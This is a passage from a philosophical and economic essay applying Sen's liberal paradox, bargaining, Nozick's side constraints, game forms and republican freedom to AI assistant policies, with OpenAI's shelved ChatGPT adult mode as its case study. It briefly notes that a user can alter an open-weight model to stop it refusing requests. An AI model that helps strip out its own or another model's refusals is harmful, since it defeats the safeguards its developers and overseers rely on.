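The swap works only if each person cares what the other does. In the usual dispute, Ana wants her story and doesn't mind what Ben reads, while Ben wants both assistants off. He can offer to give up explicit fiction, but he doesn't want it anyway and she doesn't care whether he reads it. He can still try to persuade her that her life would be better without it, as Mill would have allowed. If that fails, he can only offer her something she values, such as money, in exchange for her right.

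Suppose the story is worth $5 to Ana and stopping it is worth $8 to Ben. If he pays her any amount between $5 and $8 to give it up, both are better off. If stopping it is worth only $3 to him, no payment will work and she reads her story. In this simple case, giving Ben the right instead would change who pays but not whether Ana gets the story. If stopping it is worth $3 to him, for example, she could buy his permission for $4.

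However, Ana may not be the only person who wants an explicit AI story. If Ben pays her not to request one, others can still do so, and people who never meant to ask have a reason to say that they will. The cost of preventing all explicit AI fiction would rise with every person who learned about the payments.

### A thousand objectors

Ben might share the cost with others who object. Suppose a thousand people each lose one cent from Ana's story, $10 in all. If each contributed 0.6 cents, they could offer her $6 to give up something worth $5 to her, and each would still gain 0.4 cents. But if Ben keeps his 0.6 cents, the others still raise $5.994, Ana still accepts, and Ben benefits without paying, which economists call free riding. Every other objector can reason the same way, and if enough of them do, the group can't make an offer Ana would accept.

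The objectors could agree that nobody pays unless everybody does. Ben then has a reason to contribute, because the plan fails without him, but it also fails if anyone else forgets, refuses or demands a discount. Collecting each 0.6-cent contribution from a stranger would also cost more than it raised.

Giving each objector the right to stop the story creates the opposite difficulty. Suppose the story is worth $5 to Ana and would cost each of a hundred objectors one cent. She could pay them two cents each, $2 in all, and leave everybody better off. But the last objector to agree knows that Ana still has up to $3 to gain, and can demand most of it. If several objectors hold out to be last, Ana doesn't get the story.

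Paying objectors for what they say they lose is no better, because it rewards exaggeration. If each of the hundred claims ten cents instead of one, the bill is $10 and Ana gives up, although their real losses total $1. People who do not mind at all can also file claims.

Karni found the same weakness in Gibbard's rule, where no money changes hands. Suppose Angelina most wants to marry Edwin but would rather stay single than marry the judge. Edwin still ranks staying single first and her marriage to the judge last. If she is honest, his right stands and both stay single. If she falsely claims to prefer the judge to staying single, his right lapses and she marries Edwin. Edwin could retaliate by pretending to prefer her marrying the judge to her marrying him. He would then keep his right, and she would have to marry the judge or admit that she was bluffing. Karni concluded that the outcome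 depends on the players' characters and information, and that whether it is just depends on what one thinks of choices based on "threats, counter-threats, and cheating".

Ben could use this trick on Ana. Suppose he has lost all interest in explicit fiction but would still enjoy knowing that she received it. If he is honest, both assistants stay off, which is what Ana likes best. If he falsely says that he badly wants the stories and will start reading them, her right lapses under Gibbard's rule and he gets the outcome he wanted. The same bluff could work with a contract, because Ana knows his plans only from what he tells her.

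Economists have designed payment rules under which each person does best by reporting their gains and losses honestly. Under one of them, an objector whose claim changes the decision must pay for the loss this causes everyone else. If Ana gains $5, the others together claim to lose $4.95 and Ben claims to lose ten cents, then Ben's claim stops the story and he pays five cents. If he really loses only one cent from the story, lying leaves him four cents worse off. But the rule protects Ana only if objectors act separately. If Ben and Carla each claim to lose $100, either claim would stop the story alone, so neither changes the decision and neither person pays anything. A campaign group would soon discover this. The rule also requires people to put a price on every request they might object to, including requests they would otherwise never hear about.

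### Checking what somebody reads

A contract between Ana and Ben about their assistants is of little use unless each can tell whether the other keeps it. The direct way to check is to read each other's conversations, or have the company do so, but this would expose far more than the contract covers. The history that shows whether Ben has asked for explicit stories may also contain his questions about a rash, his debts and his quarrels at work. Each would give up the privacy of everything they ask to control one kind of request the other makes.

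A company could do better by offering a lock. Ben would turn explicit fiction off for a year, and Ana would get a message if he turned it back on, so she would learn only about that setting. A lock works reasonably well for a promise not to use something. It is much less useful for Ana's promise to read a story, because the company can confirm that it sent the text but not that she read it rather than just scrolling to the end.

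The lock also covers only one account with one company, so Ben can open another account or use a competitor's assistant. He can also download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the numbers that make it work, and run it on his own computer. No company then sees his requests, and he can alter the model to stop it refusing them. Ana would need access to his computer to check on him.

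How much this matters depends partly on how good such models are. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. The gap may have changed since, and it is wider for models small enough to run on an ordinary home computer. Even a gap of several years would not make a contract about explicit fiction much easier to enforce, because a passable short story doesn't require the best model, and Ben can keep a copy that is good enough for him however far the closed models advance. A larger gap would make monitoring more effective for tasks that only the strongest models can do, but few people's nosy preferences are about those tasks.

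### Where bargains work

Neighbours who barely know each other would struggle to keep such an agreement, but people who live together have a better chance because they can respond to a broken promise. Saari and Petron point out that "tit for tat", in which each player cooperates at first and then copies the other's last move, can sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma that repeats indefinitely. With their payoffs of 5 for mutual cooperation, 6 for cheating alone and 0 for mutual defection, cheating gains one point now and loses 5 in every later round, so cooperation is worthwhile as long as each player values the next round at least a sixth as much as the present one.

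This assumes that each player sees what the other did. Suppose instead that a cheat is caught only some of the time, and that the other player then ends the agreement for good. If each round is worth 90% of the one before, a chance of being caught of about 2.2% per round is enough to make cheating worse than keeping the agreement. Spouses who share a home, a bank account and perhaps a computer can easily catch each other more often than that. For strangers whose assistants run on private machines, the chance is close to zero.

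Members of a household can also trade rights with each other. The man with a companion chatbot might give it up if his wife stopped describing their arguments to her own assistant. Each would give up a private use of AI that the other minds. They wouldn't need a court, and they could easily change the arrangement if it made them unhappy. This suits only couples who can talk about the subject.

A firm owns the computers its employees use, can already keep records of how they use them at work, and can write the terms into an employment contract. Colleagues who dislike one another's use of a chatbot in shared work can agree on a common rule, and the firm can enforce it without looking into anyone's home. But an employee who signs because the alternative is unemployment has not bargained as Ana and Ben did. *Coercion contract and the limits of the market* (2007), an economics paper on free contract,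 notes that economists rely heavily on voluntary choice but say little about what makes a choice voluntary. It looks for rules, consistent with the Pareto principle, about when a government may override a contract. A term that extended the firm's rule to what employees ask their own assistants at night would be a good case for testing when an override is justified.

Students in a graded class might each use AI for their essays only because the others do, even though they would all prefer a class in which nobody did. They can promise not to use it, and the teacher can check that they keep the promise by having them write in the classroom, without searching anyone's private account. The promise covers only the essays they submit, so it gives classmates no claim over what a student asks an assistant for pleasure. Because most students are minors who cannot choose another class, the school has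 to make sure that the agreement is fair to those who would not have chosen it.

None of these conditions holds for the general users of an AI system. Most requesters want nothing that the objectors could offer in trade, the objectors cannot easily pool their money or prove how much they mind, and watching millions of private accounts and home computers would damage privacy more than the stories harm anyone. New users who have agreed to nothing also join every day. People who want to live among others who abstain can still form a smaller group, such as a religious community with its own assistant, whose members all promise not to look for explicit fiction elsewhere. If Ben joined, the promise would bind him and the other members, but Ana could go on reading next door.

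## Rights as control over one's own choices

Ana could promise to change her reading only because the decision was already hers. Sen describes this by saying that society must rank certain pairs of states as she does. Several of his critics thought this description was wrong. When Ana turns on her assistant, she settles one feature of the world herself, without anyone having to rank anything. If rights work this way, the circular rankings in Sen's proof do not arise, although the two neighbours may end up just as dissatisfied.

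### Nozick's constraints

The American philosopher Robert Nozick answered Sen in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In his view, rights remove some social states before society chooses among the rest, rather than ranking the states. If a woman has the right to live in New York or Massachusetts and chooses Massachusetts, her choice excludes the states in which she lives in New York, and society ranks only the remaining ones.

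The two neighbours, Ana and Ben, would both rather swap. Ana turns her assistant off, which removes (on, on) and (on, off). Ben turns his on, which removes (off, off) and leaves only (off, on). Society still has to decide about public features, such as whether new accounts start with explicit fiction off. If everybody prefers one default to another, given what Ana and Ben have done, society can follow that preference without overruling anyone's right. Sen's circle depends on society comparing (on, off) with (off, on), which it never does because Ana's choice has already removed (on, off).

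Nozick thought it was pointless for society to rank all the states first and let people use their rights only within that ranking, because it could just as well pick the top state and ignore rights.

Nozick called limits of this kind "side constraints", as opposed to goals. A government that aimed to minimise censorship might censor Ana to placate campaigners who would otherwise censor five other people. If it treated her right as a side constraint, it could not censor her, even though more people would lose their books as a result. He left open whether such constraints give way to prevent a catastrophe. Short of that, the faint dislikes of millions of strangers cannot together justify censoring Ana, because nobody weighs her request against them.

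### A right as a set of permitted actions

In 1981 the Swedish philosopher Peter Gärdenfors turned Nozick's idea into a formal theory, in which a right is the power of a person or group to restrict the outcome to a certain set of states. The British economist Robert Sugden defended a related view in the same decade. Wulf Gaertner, Prasanta Pattanaik and Kotaro Suzumura then set out the approach in *Individual Rights Revisited* (1992), using what economists call a game form. It has three parts:

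- the players, numbered 1 to n;
- a set Aᵢ of actions open to each player *i*; and
- a function g, which gives the social state g(a₁, …, aₙ) that results from each combination of actions.

A game form becomes a game when we add the players' rankings of the states. Rights are part of the game form, so they don't depend on what anybody prefers. Ana's right to decide about her assistant means that her set of actions contains both "on" and "off", that she may take either, and that nobody may stop her. If every user has a setting, g just records what everyone chose.

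The 1992 article illustrates the difference with two people who each choose between a white and a blue shirt. Gibbard's circle also involved shirts, but here the two people dress without seeing each other. Suppose Ana mainly wants to match Ben, Ben mainly wants to differ from Ana, and their full rankings are as follows.

| | Ben wears white | Ben wears blue |
|---|---|---|
| Ana wears white | 1st for Ana, 3rd for Ben | 4th for Ana, 2nd for Ben |
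| Ana wears blue | 3rd for Ana, 1st for Ben | 2nd for Ana, 4th for Ben |

Ana and Ben both want to avoid their worst outcome. Wearing white could give Ana her fourth-ranked outcome, while wearing blue gives her at worst her third, so she wears blue. By the same reasoning, Ben wears white.

The states "Ana blue, Ben white" and "both white" differ only in Ana's shirt, and she prefers the second. If she is decisive over that pair, society must not end up with the first while the second is available. The outcome was the first, so Sen's condition counts it as a violation of her liberty. But Ana chose her shirt from her own wardrobe, and nobody interfered. If she regrets her choice, it is because she guessed wrong about Ben, not because she had no choice.

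As in Gibbard's circle, if each person is decisive over any two outcomes that differ only in their own shirt, every combination of shirts violates Sen's condition. Under the game-form account, no combination violates anyone's rights as long as each person chose their shirt freely.

The two accounts also disagree when Ana gets what she wants without choosing it. Suppose a valet has seen Ben leave in white and locks away Ana's blue shirt. She wears white and reaches her favourite state, so the outcome matches her preference. But if liberty means control over one's own choices, the valet has taken away hers.

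### What control leaves out

Sen accepted that control matters to liberty but denied that it is all that matters. In one of his examples, a doctor must choose between two treatments for an unconscious patient. One is slightly better for her health, but the doctor knows that she would refuse it on moral grounds. The patient has no control over the choice, but if the doctor uses the treatment she would have refused, it still seems natural to say that he has failed to respect her liberty. We can see this only by comparing the outcome with what she would have chosen.

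Assistants that act on their own while their users sleep make such cases more common. If Ana has told her assistant to pick some bedtime reading, and it picks explicit fiction that it has good reason to expect her to hate, it is a poor defence to say that she could always have changed the setting.

Sen also argued that we cannot decide which actions to permit without looking at their results. A rule might let people smoke unless somebody present objects, or forbid smoking whenever somebody else is present. Both rules are game forms that give non-smokers some protection, but if non-smokers are too shy to object, only the second keeps them from breathing smoke. The same goes for the sexual picture of Carla. A right to have it deleted once she finds it permits her to act, but doesn't help her if Ben keeps the picture to himself. A law requiring her consent before he makes it is more likely to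 protect her.

Sen's third reply is that the conflict remains when rights are described as control over one's own choices. The two neighbours who would both rather swap still end up at (off, on) if each chooses freely. In *Game Forms, Rights, and the Efficiency of Social Outcomes* (1997), Deb, Pattanaik and Razzolini later showed that rights and efficiency can conflict in game forms under several assumptions about how people play.

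The game-form account removes the contradiction because it doesn't require a cyclic ranking. Two people can consistently use their rights and dislike the result. Ruling out every outcome that everyone would give up for another still requires limiting somebody's rights. But (off, on) is acceptable if people may fail to get what they both want as long as each was free to act, and that view seems more reasonable for private reading.

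### Three ways to decide a private output

Game forms are useful for AI because they show which outcomes each person can bring about. Suppose Ana wants her story. Under a user setting, her entry is "on" if she asks. Under a collective veto, which the third section described as a rival right, it is "on" if she asks and the group does not forbid it. If the developer decides, it is "on" if she asks and the developer agrees to write it. In Gärdenfors's terms, the user setting lets Ana restrict the outcome either to states in which she has the story or to states in which she doesn't. Under the other two arrangements, she can guarantee only that she doesn't have it.

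| Who decides | Liberty lost | Shared gains lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, through a setting | None, if her request affects only her own entry | The swap, unless she and Ben can keep a bargain |
| A group, through a veto | Ana's freedom to receive the story and every developer's freedom to supply it | Any banned output that a requester wants and nobody minds |
| The developer | Ana's access to this developer's version | Stories that both would want if the company could tell adults from children |

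Vetoing a story that Ben dislikes is efficient, but a veto wastes shared gains when it covers things its holders don't mind. For example, a group that dislikes erotica may obtain a ban on "sexual content" that also stops a nurse from drafting a leaflet about contraception. Nobody in the group objects to the leaflet, so banning it harms the nurse and helps no one. A veto also cannot bring about the swap, because it can only turn entries off and the swap requires turning Ana's on.

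The last two arrangements look alike to Ana because in both somebody else can say no, but Nozick would have treated them very differently. He imagined 26 women and 26 men who all rank their possible partners in the same order. The most attractive pair marry, then the next, until the last woman and the last man can only marry each other or stay single. Each would have preferred someone else, but Nozick held that their choice is still voluntary because the other fifty acted within their rights. Ana is in a similar position if ten companies each decide not to write erotica, since each is deciding what its own product will do. A veto, however, stops a developer and a customer who have already agreed, and so forbids what Nozick called "capitalist acts between consenting adults".

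The distinction is harder to apply when companies refuse because others have pressured them. A campaign group that persuades every investor and payment firm to shun erotica has no veto, since each firm could decline to go along, but Ana may have as few choices as if it did. On Nozick's account, she has no complaint as long as everyone involved acted within their rights. Anyone who cares, as Sen did, about the options people actually have will think this dismisses her complaint too quickly. Anyone who argues that Ana is entitled to the story must also explain why a company should have to write something it doesn't want to write.

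### How OpenAI's adult mode came and went

OpenAI originally planned to make erotica a user setting. In his announcement of 14 October 2025, Altman said the company had made ChatGPT restrictive out of concern for users' mental health, which made it less useful and enjoyable to many people without such problems. According to The Express Tribune's *ChatGPT to lift NSFW ban as OpenAI rolls out adult verification*, verified adults could opt in, while teenagers and unverified accounts would still get refusals. Ben's assistant would have stayed the same unless he changed the setting.

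Altman had promised ChatGPT's adult mode for December. By then OpenAI had postponed it to early 2026 because it first wanted to improve how it estimated users' ages, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT plans to launch adult mode in early 2026*. OpenAI was testing a model that had to recognise teenagers without mistaking adults for them.

In January, OpenAI met its council of advisers on well-being, whose members came from fields such as psychology and cognitive neuroscience. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, a Wall Street Journal story from March, reports that the members were unanimous and furious when they learned that the company was going ahead with X-rated talk despite their concerns. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors could gain access to the sexual content. One member, citing users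 who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, feared that OpenAI would create a "sexy suicide coach".

The council could advise but not restrict the outcome, so on the game-form account it had no right over the decision, however expert or unanimous it was. In early March OpenAI delayed the mode again, saying other products came first, though internal concerns and technical problems also played a part. Later that month it shelved the mode indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the retreat to pushback from staff, investors and advisers. Android Authority reports that OpenAI wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding on the product. Thubron, in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*, describes the decision as part of a wider move towards business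 customers and away from what the company calls "side quests".

In September 2026 A Crítica still found no launch date, and OpenAI appears not to have launched the mode by December. The plan would have let adults decide for themselves, but OpenAI made the decision, partly for reasons unrelated to the ethics of what anyone reads.

### Sorting the objections

Sen's question about nosy preferences bears on only some of what people said against the plan.

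| Objection | Who raised it | Whose life it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Children will get in | Advisers, the investor Mark Cuban | Children and their parents |
| Users will become dependent, use it compulsively or want ever more extreme material | Advisers and staff | The adult user |
| It will crowd out offline relationships | Staff | The user, and perhaps a partner |
| It may bring scandal and lawsuits | Investors | The company and its owners |
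| Sexualised AI has troubling "ethical implications" | Staff and investors | Not specified |

The first objection is a claim of harm to others. In Cuban's version, parents and schools would stop trusting ChatGPT, as Roytburg (2025) reported the day after the announcement in *Mark Cuban warns that OpenAI’s new plan to allow adults-only erotica*. The fear had some basis, since the Wall Street Journal's sources said that OpenAI's age-prediction system had at one point classified about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, so that error rate could let millions of them through.

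If minors can pass the age check, the setting is also less private than it looked. Suppose 1,000 accounts belong to 900 adults and 100 minors, the system passes all the adults and 12 of the minors, and everyone who passes turns the mode on. If each adult gains $5, the adults gain $4,500. Harm worth more than $375 to each of the 12 minors would outweigh that, even with nosy preferences left out. If a stricter check let only one minor through, the harm to that child would have to exceed $4,500. The objection therefore supports better checks at least as much as a ban, though stricter checks may require adults to hand over identity documents, which some will reasonably refuse to do.

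OpenAI has since tried to separate minors from adults by releasing a stricter version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. Bonifacic (2026), in *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*, reports that the company would try to enrol young users automatically. Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews technology for families, tested this version and found that its guardrails did not work as promised, according to Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*. This finding is a further reason to doubt that the company can keep children out of an adult mode, but it gives Ben no reason to object to Ana's story if she has proved her age.

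When the user is an adult, worries about dependence are paternalist and therefore nosy, but they rest on a factual claim that nobody yet has good data on. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave the lack of hard data as a reason for its long-term research. Ana might want the results as much as her critics do. If the research found a serious risk, she could turn the mode off, and the remaining dispute would be about adults who know the risk and accept it. The case for overruling an adult's choice is strongest during a suicidal crisis, when that choice may be a poor guide to what the person wants.

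Investors who fear a lawsuit are worried about their own money, so their objection is hardly nosy. Only the last objection might be nosy in Ben's sense. NDTV's *OpenAI Abandons ChatGPT's Adult Mode, Days After Shutting Down Sora* mentions concern about both safety and the ethical implications of sexualised AI, but doesn't explain the ethical concern. A company's staff can also have moral views about what they help to make, and a writer who declines to write pornography isn't meddling in anyone's reading. So little in the recorded objections to adult mode is plainly nosy. Perhaps few of the people involved had nosy objections, or perhaps they knew that objections about harm would be more persuasive.

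### A liberty that the company can take back

If OpenAI had launched the mode and Ana had turned it on, she would have decided what she read, but only for as long as OpenAI let her. In the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit's "republican" theory of freedom, this dependence is the main problem. He holds that people are free only when nobody has the power to interfere arbitrarily in their choices. A slave whose kind master never gives an order is still unfree, because the master could start giving orders at any time.

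Pettit saw parallels between his republican view of freedom and Sen's view. List (2004), in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?*, argues that Pettit's view also faces Sen's paradox. List's formal version of republican freedom is very similar to Sen's minimal liberalism, and it conflicts with the weak Pareto principle in the same way if a rule must handle every combination of preferences. Replacing non-interference with security from interference therefore doesn't avoid the paradox.

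List adds that republicans cannot easily escape Sen's conflict by restricting the domain, that is, by assuming that troublesome preferences do not occur. A liberal may accept that Ana is free because none of her neighbours is nosy, but a republican would object that her freedom then depends on their staying tolerant. For a republican, her right has to hold whatever Ben comes to want, including in the cases where it produces the conflict.

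To ensure that users never end up in one state when another would be better for all of them, a company would need the power to change Ana's and Ben's settings whenever both would be happier with the swap. On Pettit's view, the company dominates them as soon as it has this power to override their choices. If it gives up the power, their freedom is secure, but they may be stuck with (off, on).

As things stand, OpenAI's users have little security in what ChatGPT will write for them. Altman announced a liberty in October and the company withdrew it in March, before anyone had used it. Users could not always tell what the rule was in the meantime. In a forum post titled *OpenAI: The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, one of them complained that ChatGPT's own answers ruled out explicit content for good, although Altman had promised the opposite. (A chatbot's answers are weak evidence of its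 maker's plans, but the user had few better sources.)

Some interference is not arbitrary in Pettit's sense, such as an age check that a legislature adopts after public debate, with courts to correct mistakes, as opposed to a chief executive's change of mind. A company could make its own decisions less arbitrary by promising notice before it withdraws a setting, giving reasons and hearing appeals, without promising to write erotica for ever. Ana also depends less on any one company if she can switch to another, and least if she runs an open-weight model on her own computer, because nobody can take the model back.

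### Behaviour that all users share

Some decisions about an AI system cannot be left to each user. Suppose a company is considering having software read every conversation for threats of violence. If users could opt out, those planning violence would. The policy must therefore be the same for everyone, which leaves no private choice for Sen's condition to protect. Applying the condition anyway would require letting at least two people each dictate some part of the surveillance policy. Curello and Sinander (2020) make this point about state surveillance in *The preference lattice* and propose another condition for such cases.

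The approach starts from a list of pairs of options, written x ≥ y, where society may rank y strictly above x only if everyone agrees. For surveillance, y would be the more intrusive option. A rule "respects justified objections" if, whenever x ≥ y and at least one person strictly prefers x, society ranks x strictly above y. If someone is merely indifferent, society must rank x at least as high as y.

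This too can conflict with unanimity. For example, the options might be, from least to most intrusive, no scanning, scanning that only warns the user, and scanning that reports threats to the police. Ana thinks that if software must read her messages, it should at least do some good, so she ranks police reports first, no scanning second and warnings last. Ben ranks warnings first, police reports second and no scanning last. Ana's objection makes society rank no scanning above warnings, and Ben's makes it rank warnings above police reports. If society's ranking is transitive, it must then put no scanning above police reports, although both Ana and Ben prefer police reports.

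Curello and Sinander respond by weakening the Pareto principle. Society should follow a unanimous preference unless a chain of justified objections supports the opposite ranking. Here such a chain runs from no scanning through warnings to police reports, so no scanning still ranks highest, even though everyone prefers police reports to it.

Even the weakened principle can fail when a policy can be intrusive in two separate ways. Suppose the company could keep every conversation for a year in case investigators want it, scan for threats, do both, or do neither. Keeping or scanning alone is more intrusive than doing neither and less intrusive than doing both, but neither one is more intrusive than the other.

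| Place | Ana's ranking | Ben's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | Keep only | Both |
| 2nd | Both | Scan only |
| 3rd | Scan only | Neither |
| 4th | Neither | Keep only |

Ben objects to "keeping only" when the alternative is "neither", so "neither" ranks above "keeping only". Ana objects to "both" when the alternative is "keeping only", so "keeping only" ranks above "both". But Ana and Ben agree that "both" is better than "scanning only" and that "scanning only" is better than "neither". No objection blocks either preference, so "both" ranks above "scanning only", which ranks above "neither", and the ranking is circular again.

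Curello and Sinander prove exactly which sets of constraints avoid this for every combination of preferences. One kind is a single chain of options, which may branch at one end into several options that the constraints do not compare with one another. The other is one option with several branching directly from it, plus any number of options that the constraints do not involve. The second kind includes a simple protection for the status quo, under which society needs everyone's consent to replace an old policy with one that was already available, but not with a newly invented one. With three options or fewer, an acceptable rule always exists. Real privacy policies differ in many respects at once, so a company that tried to protect users against every kind of intrusion would soon fall outside these cases.

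The condition also gives very few people a great deal of power. Among millions of users, somebody will object to almost any step, so the social ranking will nearly always favor the least intrusive option, even if the only objector is the man whose threats the software would have found. It therefore matters a great deal whether an objection is justified, but the theorem takes the answer as given. If a company could write explicit fiction only for everyone or for no one, a constraint against permissive policies would let Ben keep the ban in place by himself, and a constraint against restrictive policies would let Ana prevent it by herself.
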